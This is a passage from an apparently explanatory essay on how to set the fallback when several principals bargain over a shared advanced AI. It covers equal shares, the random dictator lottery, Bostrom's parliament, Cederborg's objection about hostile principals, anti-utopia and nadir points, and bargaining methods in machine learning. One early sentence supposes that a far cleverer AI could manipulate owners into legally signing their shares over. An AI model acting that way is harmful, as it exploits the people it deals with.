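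Cederborg would give each person influence over the preferences any AI adopts about that person, so that fewer AIs aim to hurt Steve to begin with. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* extends his criticism to any AI built to do what a group wants. That criticism seems too pessimistic when the group is two countries that mostly want power stations and hospitals, but it is a fair worry when the group is billions of people, some of whom care a great deal about punishing strangers.

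Owners may also lose their shares without violence. *On Owning Galaxies* warns that an AI far cleverer than people could find a legally binding way to get them to sign everything over. If B's half came with a much weaker AI than A's, B might face a milder version of the same danger.

### Selling a share

Ordinary trade can also undo an equal division. In the epilogue to *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the arrival of superhuman AI goes well, everyone gets an equal claim on space and can sell it. The rich buy other people's galaxies, which turns the wealth they happened to have before AI into permanent ownership of space.

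*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* objects that this would decide how long people live. Someone with a thousand galaxies has about a thousand times as much usable energy as someone with one, and could use it to stay alive, or keep a mind running, about a thousand times as long. The essay compares the plan to Russia after the Soviet Union, where citizens received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few people controlled the companies within a decade. It proposes either forbidding people to sell, borrow against or lease out their shares for a thousand years, or distributing only the nearest resources now and leaving the rest for later rounds.

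A commenter on *AI 2040* doubts that most people would sell, or even could, because if everyone on Earth owned a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, there might not be enough money in the world to buy out more than a small minority. That is plausible if owners hold out for a price close to what their claims will eventually be worth. But the Russian sellers didn't hold out for that much, and a person who needs medicine this year may not either.

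The same goes for B. In the middle of an epidemic, it might sell its half of the computing power for a few shipments of vaccine. A ban on all trade would prevent that, but it would leave the countries with 45 and 30 units and eliminate the surplus. The countries could instead forbid permanent sales and pool their halves for a few years at a time, so that B got its half back at the end of each term.

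## An equal chance of controlling the AI

An arbitrator who doesn't want to divide the computing power can instead give each principal an equal chance of controlling the whole AI. Under this equal-chance fallback, if the principals fail to agree, a fair lottery picks one of them and the AI pursues only that principal's goals. Each principal's fallback score is its average score over all possible winners. Researchers call this the random dictator point. The lottery need never take place, because its purpose is to set the baseline scores from which the principals measure their gains.

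If countries A and B fail to agree, a coin toss decides which one gets all 100 units of the AI's work, and the other gets none. A country with linear values likes this coin toss exactly as much as 50 units for certain, so each country has a fallback of 50. The only split that both will accept is therefore 50–50, and the surplus from agreeing is zero.

Few governments would be indifferent to the risk of a coin toss. If only B is risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of its units, the lottery is worth just 25 guaranteed units to B but still 50 to A. Both bargaining formulas then give A about 63 units and B about 37. Different goals also create a surplus. In the earlier example with computing power and land, each country scored 100 if it had everything, so the lottery is worth 50 to each. With the lottery as the fallback, the Nash solution gives A most of the computing power and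 B all the land, for scores of about 69 for A and 61 for B.

As with equal shares, A would refuse a 50–50 split if it could leave and get 60 units from its own AI.

### A parliament that bargains as if by lottery

The idea came into discussions of AI from moral philosophy. In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) suggests that a person unsure which moral theory is right should imagine a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's confidence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides.

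With ordinary voting, a theory with 51 per cent of the delegates would always get its way. To avoid this, Bostrom has the delegates bargain as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes always wins. Someone who assigns 90 per cent probability to egoism and 10 per cent to total utilitarianism might then live selfishly except for donating some income to research on existential risks. Bostrom calls the parliament a kind of metaphor and doesn't think it is exactly correct.

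Newberry and Ord (2021) develop this idea in more detail in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. They call the voting rule proportional chances voting and distinguish it from a random dictatorship, because the delegates negotiate first and may all end up voting for a compromise. If the negotiations fail and all the delegates vote for their favourite option, the parliament falls back on a random dictatorship.

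In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Of her 100 delegates, 40 consider only human welfare and want the pie, which she would enjoy most. The other 60 represent three views that all condemn pork, and ten of these delegates also object to the clams. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on the curry, since nobody strongly objects to it. But Kira would enjoy the curry least, so the 40 delegates would rather have the lottery unless the others offer them a concession on another decision. The curry can still win, because the other 60 delegates outnumber them in the final count.

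So the secret switch to counting votes restores some of the majority's power. A designer who computes the Nash solution with the lottery as the fallback avoids this problem, since that solution never leaves a principal worse off than its fallback. Real principals would also discover the switch. Newberry and Ord admit that delegates in a real parliament would notice it over time, and two governments would read the rules before signing.

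In 2023, davidad proposed the Nash version for advanced AI in the last item of *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*. He wrote that any plan for using such an AI should come as close as possible to a fair improvement for every citizen. All stakeholders would submit their own models of the world and specifications, and the system would search for a Nash solution with the random dictator as the fallback. He also gave a practical reason, which is that engineers and governments need to feel good about the project and work together without hiding their goals.

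### What the lottery guarantees

The lottery treats principals alike without anyone having to predict what would happen if the talks failed. It requires knowing only what each principal would do with full control, and a procedure that computes a Nash solution has to know the principals' goals anyway. A also gains nothing by rushing to build data centres before the talks, because data centres don't improve its chance of winning the lottery.

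But treating principals "alike" means giving each one an equal chance, so the arguments over whether to count countries or people come up again, and A could again gain by splitting into two principals.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that bargaining can sometimes lead to the lottery even when the lottery isn't the fallback. Suppose two parties disagree about which of two options is better, and the only other choices are lotteries between them. If each party measures its gains from the option it likes less, the Nash solution is the lottery itself. With weights of 60 and 40 per cent, it gives the first party's favourite a 60 per cent chance. For A and B the two options are 100–0 and 0–100, so a designer who set both fallbacks at zero would also have ended up at 50–50.

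The result changes when there is a good compromise. In another of their examples, each party scores 1 if it gets its way and 0 if the other does, but a third option gives both 0.7. The Nash solution picks the third option for any weight between 0.3 and 0.7. With equal weights, it would also pick that option if the parties measured their gains from the lottery, which is worth 0.5 to each.

Economists have turned the lottery into a minimum standard for bargaining rules, called midpoint domination. It requires that every party do at least as well as it would on average if each had an equal chance of holding all the bargaining power. In *An Axiomatization of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, de Clippel (2004) calls this average outcome a natural reference point for parties of equal bargaining ability, and thinks it needs amending only because it can be inefficient. He proves that the Nash solution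 is the only rule that meets both midpoint domination and a second condition, at least when the frontier is smooth. The second condition is that the agreed deal should stay the same if the fallback moves part of the way towards it.

Other rules also meet the standard. *Randomized dictatorship and the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution* (2014) derives one of them, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, from midpoint domination and three further conditions. *Axiomatic bargaining theory* (Karos and Rachmilevitch, 2025) uses five conditions to derive a rule that gives each party its average from the lottery and then divides the rest equally. In the example of computing power and land, that rule would give both countries a score of about 64, whereas the Nash solution gave them 69 and 61. But dividing gains equally requires comparing the two countries' scores, and the answer changes if one country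 rescales its own. For unequal chances, *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Anbarci and Sun, 2012) uses a similar standard to derive the weighted Nash solutions.

These theorems use a more restricted lottery than the one in Bostrom's parliament. In de Clippel's version, whoever has all the bargaining power must still leave the others at or above a fallback that already exists. Suppose the solo AIs set that fallback, at 60 for A and 5 for B. If A has all the power, the split is 95–5, and if B has it, 60–40. The average is 77.5–22.5, the same as an equal split of the surplus, so A keeps its full 55-point lead from the fallback. Midpoint domination concerns this restricted lottery, so it is not evidence that an unrestricted one is fair.

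The unrestricted lottery also has two technical gaps. One, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note, is that it is well defined only if each party has a single favourite option, or if nobody else cares which of its favourites it picks. Suppose A could use only 70 units and didn't care what happened to the other 30. If A won, it might waste them or leave them to B. A's fallback is 35 either way, but B's is 50 if A would waste them and 65 if A would leave them. The final split between A and B is 42.5–57.5 in the first case and 35–65 in the second, so 7.5 units depend on a choice that doesn't matter to A.

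The other gap is how much the principals decide at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who has equal confidence in two moral theories and faces two choices. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to homeless people or to preventing human extinction. The theories disagree about both choices, but one choice matters far more under the first theory and the other matters far more under the second. If she treats the choices separately, she tosses a coin for each, and each theory scores 0 on average. If she treats them as one, she can follow each theory on the choice that matters more under it, and both score 9 out of a possible 10.

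Two countries would therefore do better to bargain over the AI's whole programme than over one project at a time. But the larger the package, the harder it is to work out what anyone should accept. Newberry and Ord face the same difficulty. They say a single vote on everything one might ever do would avoid inconsistent decisions but be almost useless as practical guidance.

### Principals who want others hurt

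Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), proposed by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, would have a superintelligence do what people now alive would want if they knew what it knew, had considered all the arguments and understood themselves better. It would act on these wishes to the extent that most people would agree. Arbital's article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* uses Bostrom's parliament to explain how a few people who care strongly could outweigh many who care weakly. For example, a small group that strongly opposed cruelty to animals could prevent it, because hardly anyone would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence could provide for everybody.

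*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) shows that people who want to do harm get the same leverage. Cederborg assumes that every person has a delegate who represents them perfectly, so the trouble doesn't come from the AI misreading anyone. In his scenario, a small number of fanatics consider everyone else a heretic and want the AI to hurt heretics as much as it can. They think heretics deserve it, so they aren't bluffing.

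The delegates bargain as if chance will settle the vote, so the fanatics' votes for the maximum punishment seem to carry a real risk. The fanatics would give up a small chance of the maximum punishment in return for a large chance of a lesser one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a heretic scores the lesser punishment at −10 and the maximum at −10,000, and that the fanatics hold 1 per cent of the votes. A 1 per cent chance of the maximum gives the heretic an average score of −100. Certain punishment at −10 is better, so the heretics' delegates vote for it as the best deal they can get, and the AI hurts nearly everyone.

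The lesser punishment can also be terrible, provided only that the AI can think of something far worse. Cederborg considers this a very safe assumption.

Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note that he added to Arbital in 2023, and gave a simpler version. Suppose that 1 per cent of people would create hell for everyone else. Heaven is worth +1 to the others, nothing at all is worth 0 and hell is worth −100. The lottery gives the others heaven 99 per cent of the time and hell 1 per cent of the time, so their fallback is

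0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01.

Since this is less than zero, they would accept a deal that gave them nothing. The hostile 1 per cent can therefore demand all the resources for their own purposes, in return for doing no harm.

Whether they would get that much depends on the bargaining rule and on what else they want. Suppose there are 100 principals, one of them hostile, and the Nash formula weights them equally. The hostile principal assigns a score of 1 to hell for the others, 0 to heaven for them, and v to having all the resources for harmless projects. If it takes a share r of the resources, each of the others scores 1 − r. The Nash solution gives the hostile principal a share of about 0.01 + 0.01/v.

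| What the hostile principal thinks of having all the resources for harmless projects | Its share |
|---|---|
| As good as hell for the others | 2% |
| A tenth as good | 11% |
| A fiftieth as good | 51% |
| A hundredth as good | Practically all |

A principal that was only selfish would get 1 per cent. One that hated the others but would readily accept something else instead of hurting them would get 2 per cent, and one that cared about little except hurting them would get nearly everything. Cederborg describes the same pattern in the comments on his post. Someone who wants everyone else punished might accept a bonus instead, such as extra influence over distant galaxies, and the more hateful the person, the larger the bonus. If no bonus is enough, the bargain has to include actual harm, as it does with the fanatics.

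An outcome less extreme than hell can also shift the split between two countries. Suppose that B would use the AI to ruin A if it won the lottery, and that A scores its own ruin at −100. A's fallback falls from 50 to 0, B's stays at 50, and the split becomes 25–75. If A scores ruin at −200, B gets all 100 units. If each would ruin the other and both score ruin equally, the split returns to 50–50, but failing to agree would now mean ruin for whichever country lost the lottery.

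The delegates in Cederborg's parliament know what people really want. But governments would report their own goals, so B could gain the same 25 extra units by inventing a hatred of A or encouraging a real one at home.

Yudkowsky concluded that the objection was more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV. The parliament had been part of the public proposal for years by then.

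One commenter on Cederborg's post objected that the argument resembles Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss determines a decision. If there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be for someone, the lesser punishment may be almost as bad as the maximum, and a heretic would have no reason to accept the lesser one for certain to avoid a small chance of the maximum. Cederborg agrees that heretics would not accept the lesser punishment in that case. But he answers that a chance of one in a hundred, or even one in a thousand, isn't tiny, and that a superintelligence could find something far worse than any human can imagine. His point about probabilities seems stronger, since Yudkowsky's numbers stop at −100, which is already enough to push everyone else below zero.

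### Taking the harm out

Dropping the lottery and letting the majority decide would leave the hostile 1 per cent powerless. Cederborg rejects this because any united majority, however narrow, could then do whatever it liked to everyone else. With Yudkowsky's numbers, 51 per cent of people could choose hell for the other 49. The lottery was meant to prevent this, so removing it would only replace the danger from small hostile groups with a danger from hostile majorities.

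Cederborg's own remedy keeps the parliament but changes which preferences count. The AI would count a preference about another person only if it reflected concern for that person's well-being or that person approved of the AI taking it into account. The fanatics' wish to punish heretics fails both tests, so their delegates can no longer threaten the maximum punishment. If a hostile winner would then leave the others with nothing, their fallback in Yudkowsky's example rises from −0.01 to 0.99.

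This removes the leverage in Cederborg's example, but it creates other problems. Suppose A wants B to give up its missiles. The AI would ignore this preference because it is about B, isn't for B's good, and doesn't have B's approval. A might well refuse to join on those terms. A could say that its preference is about its own safety, but B could give the same reason for wanting A ruined. The first test also requires somebody to decide whose idea of well-being counts, since an inquisitor who sincerely believes that pain saves souls is, in his own eyes, concerned for the heretic's well-being.

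The rule also doesn't protect A from harm that B causes out of indifference rather than malice. If B won the lottery, it might cover A's farmland with solar panels because it wanted electricity. The rule wouldn't prevent this, because B's preference is about land, not about A. A's fallback would still be 0 and it would still get 25 units in the deal, just as if B had hated it. Cederborg describes this kind of influence over preferences about oneself as necessary but not sufficient for safety, and admits that it is very underspecified, with many arbitrary borderline cases.

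In January 2025, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* extended this diagnosis to several proposed goals for an AI, treating them all as versions of doing what a group wants. On that view, replacing the lottery can't be enough, because Steve would still have no meaningful say over which preferences about him the AI adopted. The options are then to give up on building an AI that serves a group, or to give each person that say before bargaining starts. The second is less drastic, but an agreement between governments would then also have to protect individual citizens from what their own governments want done to them.

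Still, malicious preferences do much less damage with some other fallbacks. If the fallback is the world without the AI, the fanatics can block a deal, but they can't make everyone else bargain from hell, because they couldn't create it without a superintelligence. With solo AIs as the fallback, more harm is possible, but only as much as a principal could really do. The lottery gives even the weakest principal a chance at unlimited power over the rest. The deeper fault is therefore letting a fallback include harm to others, and the unrestricted lottery makes that harm as large as possible.

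That suggests keeping the lottery but limiting what the winner may do. When Cederborg raised his objection in the comments on davidad's list, davidad replied that his random dictator could choose only among outcomes that leave nobody worse off than if there were no superintelligence, which rules out hurting heretics.

This is de Clippel's tame lottery, with the world without the AI as the existing fallback. In the case where B was growing quickly, A would have had 12 units in that world and B 14. If A wins the lottery, it can take 86 units and must leave B 14, and if B wins, it can take 88 and must leave A 12. On average A gets 49 and B gets 51, the same split as when the forecast itself was the fallback. The lottery therefore doesn't change the deal for countries with linear values, though it can when the frontier is curved. In both cases the principals still need the forecast, which the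 lottery was supposed to make unnecessary.

Cederborg accepted that davidad's version was importantly different, then gave an example in which it fails. Gregg and Jeff are both so committed to punishing heretics that they would not accept any AI that neglected this duty, whatever they got in return. They define heretics differently, and everyone is a heretic to at least one of them. Davidad's version rules out hurting people, but in this case it also rules out helping them, because any improvement in anyone's life makes the world worse in Gregg's or Jeff's view. Two such people in a population of billions would be enough to rule out every outcome in which anyone's life gets better.

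Bob and Dave are less stubborn, but they create a different problem. Bob thinks that half of all people are heretics and wants them hurt, while Dave wants people's lives to be as good as possible on average. The deals that both prefer to a world without superintelligence make the heretics' lives much worse and everyone else's much better. If Bob and Dave are the only principals, no principal objects. Including the heretics as principals would protect them from such a deal, but then people like Gregg and Jeff would have to be included too.

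Cederborg would solve both cases by adding his rule about preferences to davidad's limit. Gregg's anger that a heretic is happy would no longer count as a loss to him, so it couldn't block an improvement, and Bob couldn't demand punishment in exchange for his consent. The limit would also cover harm done out of indifference, which the rule misses, since a winning B couldn't take A's farmland if that left A worse off than in a world without the AI. But the missiles would remain a problem. A could still refuse to sign an agreement that ignored its wish to disarm B, and neither the rule nor the limit gives A a reason to stay.

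## Fallbacks calculated from the available options

The equal-chance fallback requires only the principals' scores for the options, not a prediction of what would happen without a deal. Other fallbacks can be calculated from the same scores. Most of them do not describe what anyone expects to happen if the talks fail, and often no option would produce the calculated result.

One practical merit of these fallbacks is that they shift when all of a principal's scores shift by the same amount. In the earlier example where A's engineers added 30 to all of A's scores, a fallback calculated from the scores would also have risen by 30, and the split would have stayed at 50–50.

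### The anti-utopia point

The anti-utopia point gives every principal the worst result it could get from any available option. For a principal with utility function u, the fallback is

min u(x), over all available options x.

The worst split for each country gives it none of the AI's work, so the anti-utopia point is (0, 0) and the deal is 50–50. No single split leaves both countries with nothing. The designer gets the point by combining each country's result from its own worst split.

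Now suppose the engineers add an option in which the AI shuts down B's power grid. This would leave B at −40 and do nothing for A, so nobody would choose it. But the anti-utopia point is now (0, −40), the surplus is 140, and the Nash solution gives A 70 units and B 30. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves less, to about 58–42. (The two formulas stop agreeing here because no option gives A more than 100 units, however little B would accept.)

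The new option affects B much as a threat would, but A only has to get the option onto the list, without making a threat or convincing anyone that it would carry one out.

A very capable AI makes this worse because its options include terrible outcomes. If the worst it could do is −1,000 for A and −1,100 for B, the Nash solution gives A all 100 units. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is less sensitive to these extremes and gives A about 52 units and B about 48.

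In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, the same thing can happen to a charity. Abdullah awards grants and is unsure whether animals matter morally. He can fund cash transfers, leaflets promoting veganism, or an attempt to eradicate a local disease that harms people and some animals. These options score 10, 20 and 15 under a theory that counts all sentient creatures, and 10, 0 and 9 under a theory that counts only humans. If he is equally confident in both theories, the anti-utopia point is (10, 0) and the Nash solution is to fund the eradication attempt.

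A fourth applicant then proposes to study migraine by injecting rats with random chemicals, which the theories score at −50 and 0. Both theories prefer cash transfers to this proposal, but adding it lowers the fallback to (−50, 0). The Nash solution then switches from the eradication, whose product is now 585, to cash transfers, whose product is 600. As a result, the theory that cares about rats gets 10 instead of 15.

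### Counting only the Pareto frontier

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think Abdullah should decide as if the fourth application had never arrived. They therefore see a reason to take each party's worst result on the Pareto frontier instead of its worst result overall. Engineers who balance competing goals, such as cost and weight, call this the nadir point:

min u(x), over options x on the Pareto frontier.

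Cash transfers are better than the rat study according to both theories, so the rat study isn't on the frontier and the eradication wins again. Shutting down B's grid isn't on the frontier either, and A and B return to 50–50.

This works only while the harmful option is useless to everyone. Suppose shutting down the grid frees a little electricity for A, so the option is worth 101 to A and still −40 to B. Nothing else gives A 101, so the option is now on the frontier. The nadir point is (0, −40), and the Nash solution is 70–30 again. A one-unit benefit from an option that probably nobody would use has moved 20 units from B to A. A principal that hates another also puts harmful options on the frontier simply by wanting them, so the nadir point doesn't solve the problem of hostile principals.

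It can also be hard to find. Binois, Habbal and Picheny (2021), in *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization*, point out that the search has to explore extreme solutions that are good for a few goals and bad for the rest, which are of little interest otherwise. They describe a cheaper substitute, the pseudo-nadir point, which looks only at each principal's favourite option:

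min u(x), over the principals' favourite options x.

With two principals the nadir and pseudo-nadir points coincide. With three or more they can differ, as in this invented case with country C added:

| Plan | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's favourite | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| B's favourite | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| C's favourite | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| A and B's joint plan | 9 | 9 | 0 |

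The joint plan is no country's favourite, so the pseudo-nadir point ignores it and gives C a fallback of 4, compared with 0 under the nadir point. If the AI can mix plans, the Nash solution gives every country 6 with the pseudo-nadir point as the fallback. With the nadir point, it gives A and B about 7.3 each and C about 3.3, so C would much prefer the pseudo-nadir point.

The pseudo-nadir point can also be too low. If a principal has several equally good favourites, the designer may pick one that is needlessly bad for the other principals.

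*Multi-Dimensional Matching*, a paper on assigning agents to options, uses an average instead of a minimum. *Multi-Dimensional Matching* (2026) measures each agent's gain from its mean utility over all the options. A single terrible option then does less damage, but it matters how many times each option is on the list. To compare the three methods, suppose the designers list two basic plans for A and B, all the work for A and all the work for B, and treat every other split as a mixture. The Nash solution then gives:

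| What the designers add to the list | From the anti-utopia point | From the nadir point | From the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50–50 | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| Ruin for B, no benefit to A | 70–30 | 50–50 | 57–43 |
| Ruin for B, slight benefit to A | 70–30 | 70–30 | 73.5–26.5 |
| A second copy of "all the work for A" | 50–50 | 50–50 | 67–33 |

A could get the result in the last row by submitting the same plan twice with different wording. So whoever writes the list of options has some power over the deal under all three methods.

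### Fallbacks in machine learning

Machine learning engineers face a similar choice when they train one model on several tasks, because an adjustment that improves performance on one task may harm performance on another. In 2022, Navon and colleagues treated this as a bargain between the tasks. According to *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025), the tasks bargain over a small change to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it does, and the fallback is no change. This status quo resets at each training step, so whatever a task has gained becomes part of its next fallback.

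*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) includes a version of the method for language models trained on several objectives at once. It weights each objective by roughly the inverse of what that objective gains from the update, so an objective that gains little gets more weight. The engineer can set the learning rate and a ceiling on the weights, but not the fallback. In *Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning* (2025), the bargaining also starts from no change. The argument for that method is that its results stay the same if an engineer replaces a task's error score with, say, its logarithm. This supports using the procedure but doesn't justify starting it from no change.

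The zero point matters more when the parties are groups of people. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) train a single policy on the preferences of several groups. Members of each group say which of two answers they prefer, and the method infers the group's score for every answer. However many comparisons are collected, they reveal only the differences between scores. The Nash formula multiplies the groups' scores together, so it also requires a zero point for each group.

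Zhong and colleagues make all the scores positive by adding a large enough constant to each. They warn that a different constant may lead to a different policy, and their guarantees apply only to the constant chosen. As an invented example, suppose scores run from −10 to 10, and two groups score one policy at 8 and −8, and another at −1 and −1.

| Constant added | Product for (8, −8) | Product for (−1, −1) | Policy chosen |
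|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 57 | 100 | (−1, −1) |
| 100 | 9,936 | 9,801 | (8, −8) |

Both rows fit the same comparisons equally well. Adding 11 is the same as giving each group a fallback of −11, which is worse than anything a policy could do to it. As the constant grows, the product ranks policies more like a plain sum would, and the Nash formula protects the worse-off group less. An engineer who picked a large constant to be safe would therefore remove most of that protection.

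Other methods build the zero into their scales. *Projection Optimization* (2025) assumes that every reward lies between zero and a fixed maximum, and combines the rewards with a weighted p-norm, a family of formulas that includes the plain weighted sum. Moving the zero can change which policy wins, except with the plain sum. *GTAlign* (2025) scores an assistant's answer by the square root of the product of the user's welfare and the model's. It does defend its treatment of zero, arguing that the joint score should be zero if either side's welfare is zero, so that the model can't make up for neglecting one side by pleasing the other. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't settle how bad an answer must be for a side's welfare to count as zero.

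Some methods use an actual model's performance as the fallback. In *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026), the parties are groups whose outcomes a model predicts, and the fallback is how well a baseline model performs for each group. The paper presents this as what the groups would get if they failed to cooperate. Its rule corresponds to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, so each group gets the same fraction of its possible improvement over the baseline.

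A group that the baseline serves badly may remain worse off than others. Suppose that two groups' error rates can be any pair that adds up to 35 per cent, with neither below 10 per cent. If the baseline error rates are 30 per cent for the first group and 20 per cent for the second, the rule gives them rates of 20 and 15 per cent. If both baseline rates were 30 per cent, each group would get 17.5 per cent. So if the baseline is last year's model, the first group's disadvantage carries over into the new one.

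Foglia, Pisani and Colao (2026), in *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA*, derive the fallback from a competition between the objectives. They divide the model's parameters into blocks, assign one to each objective, and adjust each block to reduce only that objective's loss. When no objective's loss can be reduced much further by changing its own block, they record all the losses and use them as the fallback for a second, cooperative phase. They call this fallback principled because it results from the competition.

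The fallback still depends on how the parameters are divided. Binois and colleagues, who discuss the same kind of fallback, note that an arbitrary division can have unknown effects on the outcome. The engineer also decides how close to a standstill the competition must come before the fallback is recorded. The fallback isn't a strict floor, because the second phase uses a smoothed version of the Nash formula that still works when an objective is doing worse than its fallback.

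In one test, Foglia and colleagues trained a network to solve an equation for fluid flow in three regions, and their method did better than several established optimisers. Those optimisers differ from it in many ways besides the fallback, so the comparison can't show how much the fallback contributed.

### Diffractor's kinder fallbacks

*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, also proposes a fallback based on competition, and aims to make threats less rewarding. It responds to a problem with the CoCo value, a bargaining solution for parties who can pay each other. With two players, each chooses a fallback action that maximises its own result minus the other's, and they then split the surplus equally. If one player acquires a weapon that it has no interest in using, and the other would pay $1,000 to avoid it, the first can demand $500, which gives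 every player a reason to invent more harmful weapons.

Diffractor traces this to the CoCo value's assumption that having more options never hurts you. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver whose car never had a steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent will swerve. If the same driver gets a steering wheel, the opponent can demand that they take turns swerving. The extra option can leave the driver worse off, so Diffractor gives up the assumption.

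An equilibrium would replace threats as the fallback. Diffractor prefers correlated equilibria, in which each party acts on a shared random signal, like a traffic light, and nobody gains by ignoring it. Correlated equilibria are also easier to compute than ordinary Nash equilibria.

Suppose that, without a deal, countries A and B can each race to build an AI or hold back, with these invented results (A's units first):

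| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 30, 30 | 10, 35 |
| A races | 35, 10 | 0, 0 |

Racing always improves a country's position relative to its rival. Under the CoCo value, both therefore commit to racing, the fallback is (0, 0), and the split is 50–50. Under Diffractor's proposal, they can't both plan to race, because a country that expects its rival to race does better by holding back. They could toss a coin to decide who races, giving each an average of 22.5. The split is still 50–50, but if the talks collapse by accident, the countries get a total of 45 units instead of none.

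The coin toss is only one of many equilibria. In another, A always races and B always holds back, which makes the fallback 35 for A and 10 for B and the split 62.5–37.5. If B always races and A always holds back, the split is 37.5–62.5. Diffractor has no principled way to choose among the equilibria, and here the choice shifts 25 units between A and B. The fallback can also include the use of a weapon that leaves its owner's payoff unchanged, since the owner has no reason not to use it.

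With more than two parties, each party's share depends on what every possible coalition could achieve. What a coalition could achieve depends on whether the parties outside it would fight each other, act separately or team up. Diffractor calls the whole solution fairly dissatisfying, with "waaaay too many degrees of freedom", and asks readers not to treat the problem as solved, but is fairly confident that the solution addresses the central issue.

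One commenter defended threats, arguing that an agent that can choose its policy in advance should commit to driving straight ahead if that gives the best overall result, so the CoCo value doesn't rest on an absurd assumption. The commenter also suggested using whatever really happens when bargaining breaks down as the fallback, but saw that nobody observes the conflicts that agreement prevents. One would have to assume that talks sometimes fail and learn from those failures. That might work for a thousand small disputes between software agents, but two countries bargaining once over a powerful AI would have no failures to learn from.

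Another commenter suggested bargaining over the fallback itself. That bargaining would need its own fallback, but the commenter hoped each round would narrow the range of possible fallbacks until the remaining differences were no longer worth arguing about.

### Ranking the options consistently

Even with an agreed fallback, the usual formulas don't always choose as a consistent ranking of the options would. In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) consider an arbitrator who ranks all the options, including lotteries over them, according to the standard axioms of expected utility, and picks the best. They prove that no such ranking always agrees with the Nash solution, and none always agrees with the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

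The proof needs only two options. One gives the first person a utility of 1 and the second person 0, and the other does the reverse. If they disagree, both get 0. Both formulas choose the point where each person expects 0.5, which a coin toss between the options provides. The arbitrator must therefore prefer the coin toss to either option. But under expected utility, a coin toss can't be better than both of its possible outcomes.

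Peitler and Schlag acknowledge that this conflict is well known and affects any rule that treats people in symmetrical positions alike. How much it matters depends on whether one expects an arbitrator to follow these axioms. Many people would call the coin toss fairer than handing the prize to either person, without feeling irrational. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found a similar violation and didn't count it as an objection in itself. They were concerned instead that the Nash formula can rank dividing a charity budget 60–40 and tossing a weighted coin for all of it equally, when people who want to divide the money usually don't want to toss a coin for it.

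Peitler and Schlag offer an alternative, which is to add up utilities after putting them on a common scale. In its general form, each person's worst option on the menu scores 0 and their best scores 1. This method has an extreme form of the anti-utopia point's weakness. If the menu includes shutting down B's grid, B's scale stretches from 100 units to 140, so each unit for B counts for less than a unit for A. The total is then highest when A gets all 100.

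For bargaining, they first remove every option that would leave someone worse off than the disagreement alternative, then set the zero of each person's scale at that alternative. If both countries' fallbacks are zero, the option of shutting down the grid is removed and can't affect the result. This protection depends on the fallback being set independently of the list of options.

The rule also doesn't determine how A and B split the work. With linear values, their scales are equally long, so every acceptable split has the same total, as it did with equal weights in Critch's model. The rule selects a single split only when someone's utility is nonlinear. In one of Peitler and Schlag's examples, one person values a share linearly and the other's utility is the share raised to the power of two fifths. The second person gets about 35 per cent under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, 29 per cent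 under the Nash solution and 22 per cent under Peitler and Schlag's solution.

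## What happened when only the fallback changed

Under the half-surplus rule, if A's fallback rises by one unit and B's falls by one, A should get one more unit in the deal and B one fewer. Researchers can test this by changing what people would get without an agreement and keeping the rest of the bargain the same. In most of these tests, the deal moves in the predicted direction but not by the full amount.

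### Dividing ten pounds

In *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) had 176 people at the University of Aberdeen, mostly students, divide £10 in pairs. Before bargaining, each person spent five minutes turning strings of letters into numbers, and every correct string added 15p to that person's fallback. Half the participants had shorter strings, so the two people in a pair usually had quite different fallbacks. Both could see both fallbacks. Each person bargained five times, for 440 bargains in all.

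In some pairs, each person made one demand at the same time. If the demands came to more than £10, both people got their fallbacks. Other pairs had two minutes to exchange offers but couldn't send messages. For pairs that agreed, the table shows how much more a person got when their own fallback was £1 higher and the other person's was £1 lower. The half-surplus rule predicts £1 in every cell.

| | One demand each | Two minutes of offers |
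|---|---|---|
| Neither fallback above £5 | 25p | 68p |
| One fallback above £5 | 72p | 87p |

Only the 87p figure is close enough to £1 that the difference could be due to chance. In the other three cells, people clearly gained less from a strong position than the theory predicts.

In the pairs that exchanged offers, the stronger person's fallback averaged £4.30 and the weaker person's £2.59. The rule would give the stronger person about £5.86. In pairs that reached a deal, the stronger person got £5.60 on average.

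When country A's fallback is 20 and country B's is 0, the rule gives A 60 units. A would get about 57 if the two governments behaved like the students who exchanged offers, and about 52 or 53 if they behaved like those who made a single demand.

Risk aversion doesn't explain the weak response. Anbarci and Feltovich point out that under the usual models of risk aversion, the figure in every cell should still be £1 or more. Lack of practice doesn't explain it either, since the participants' response grew only slightly, if at all, over the session.

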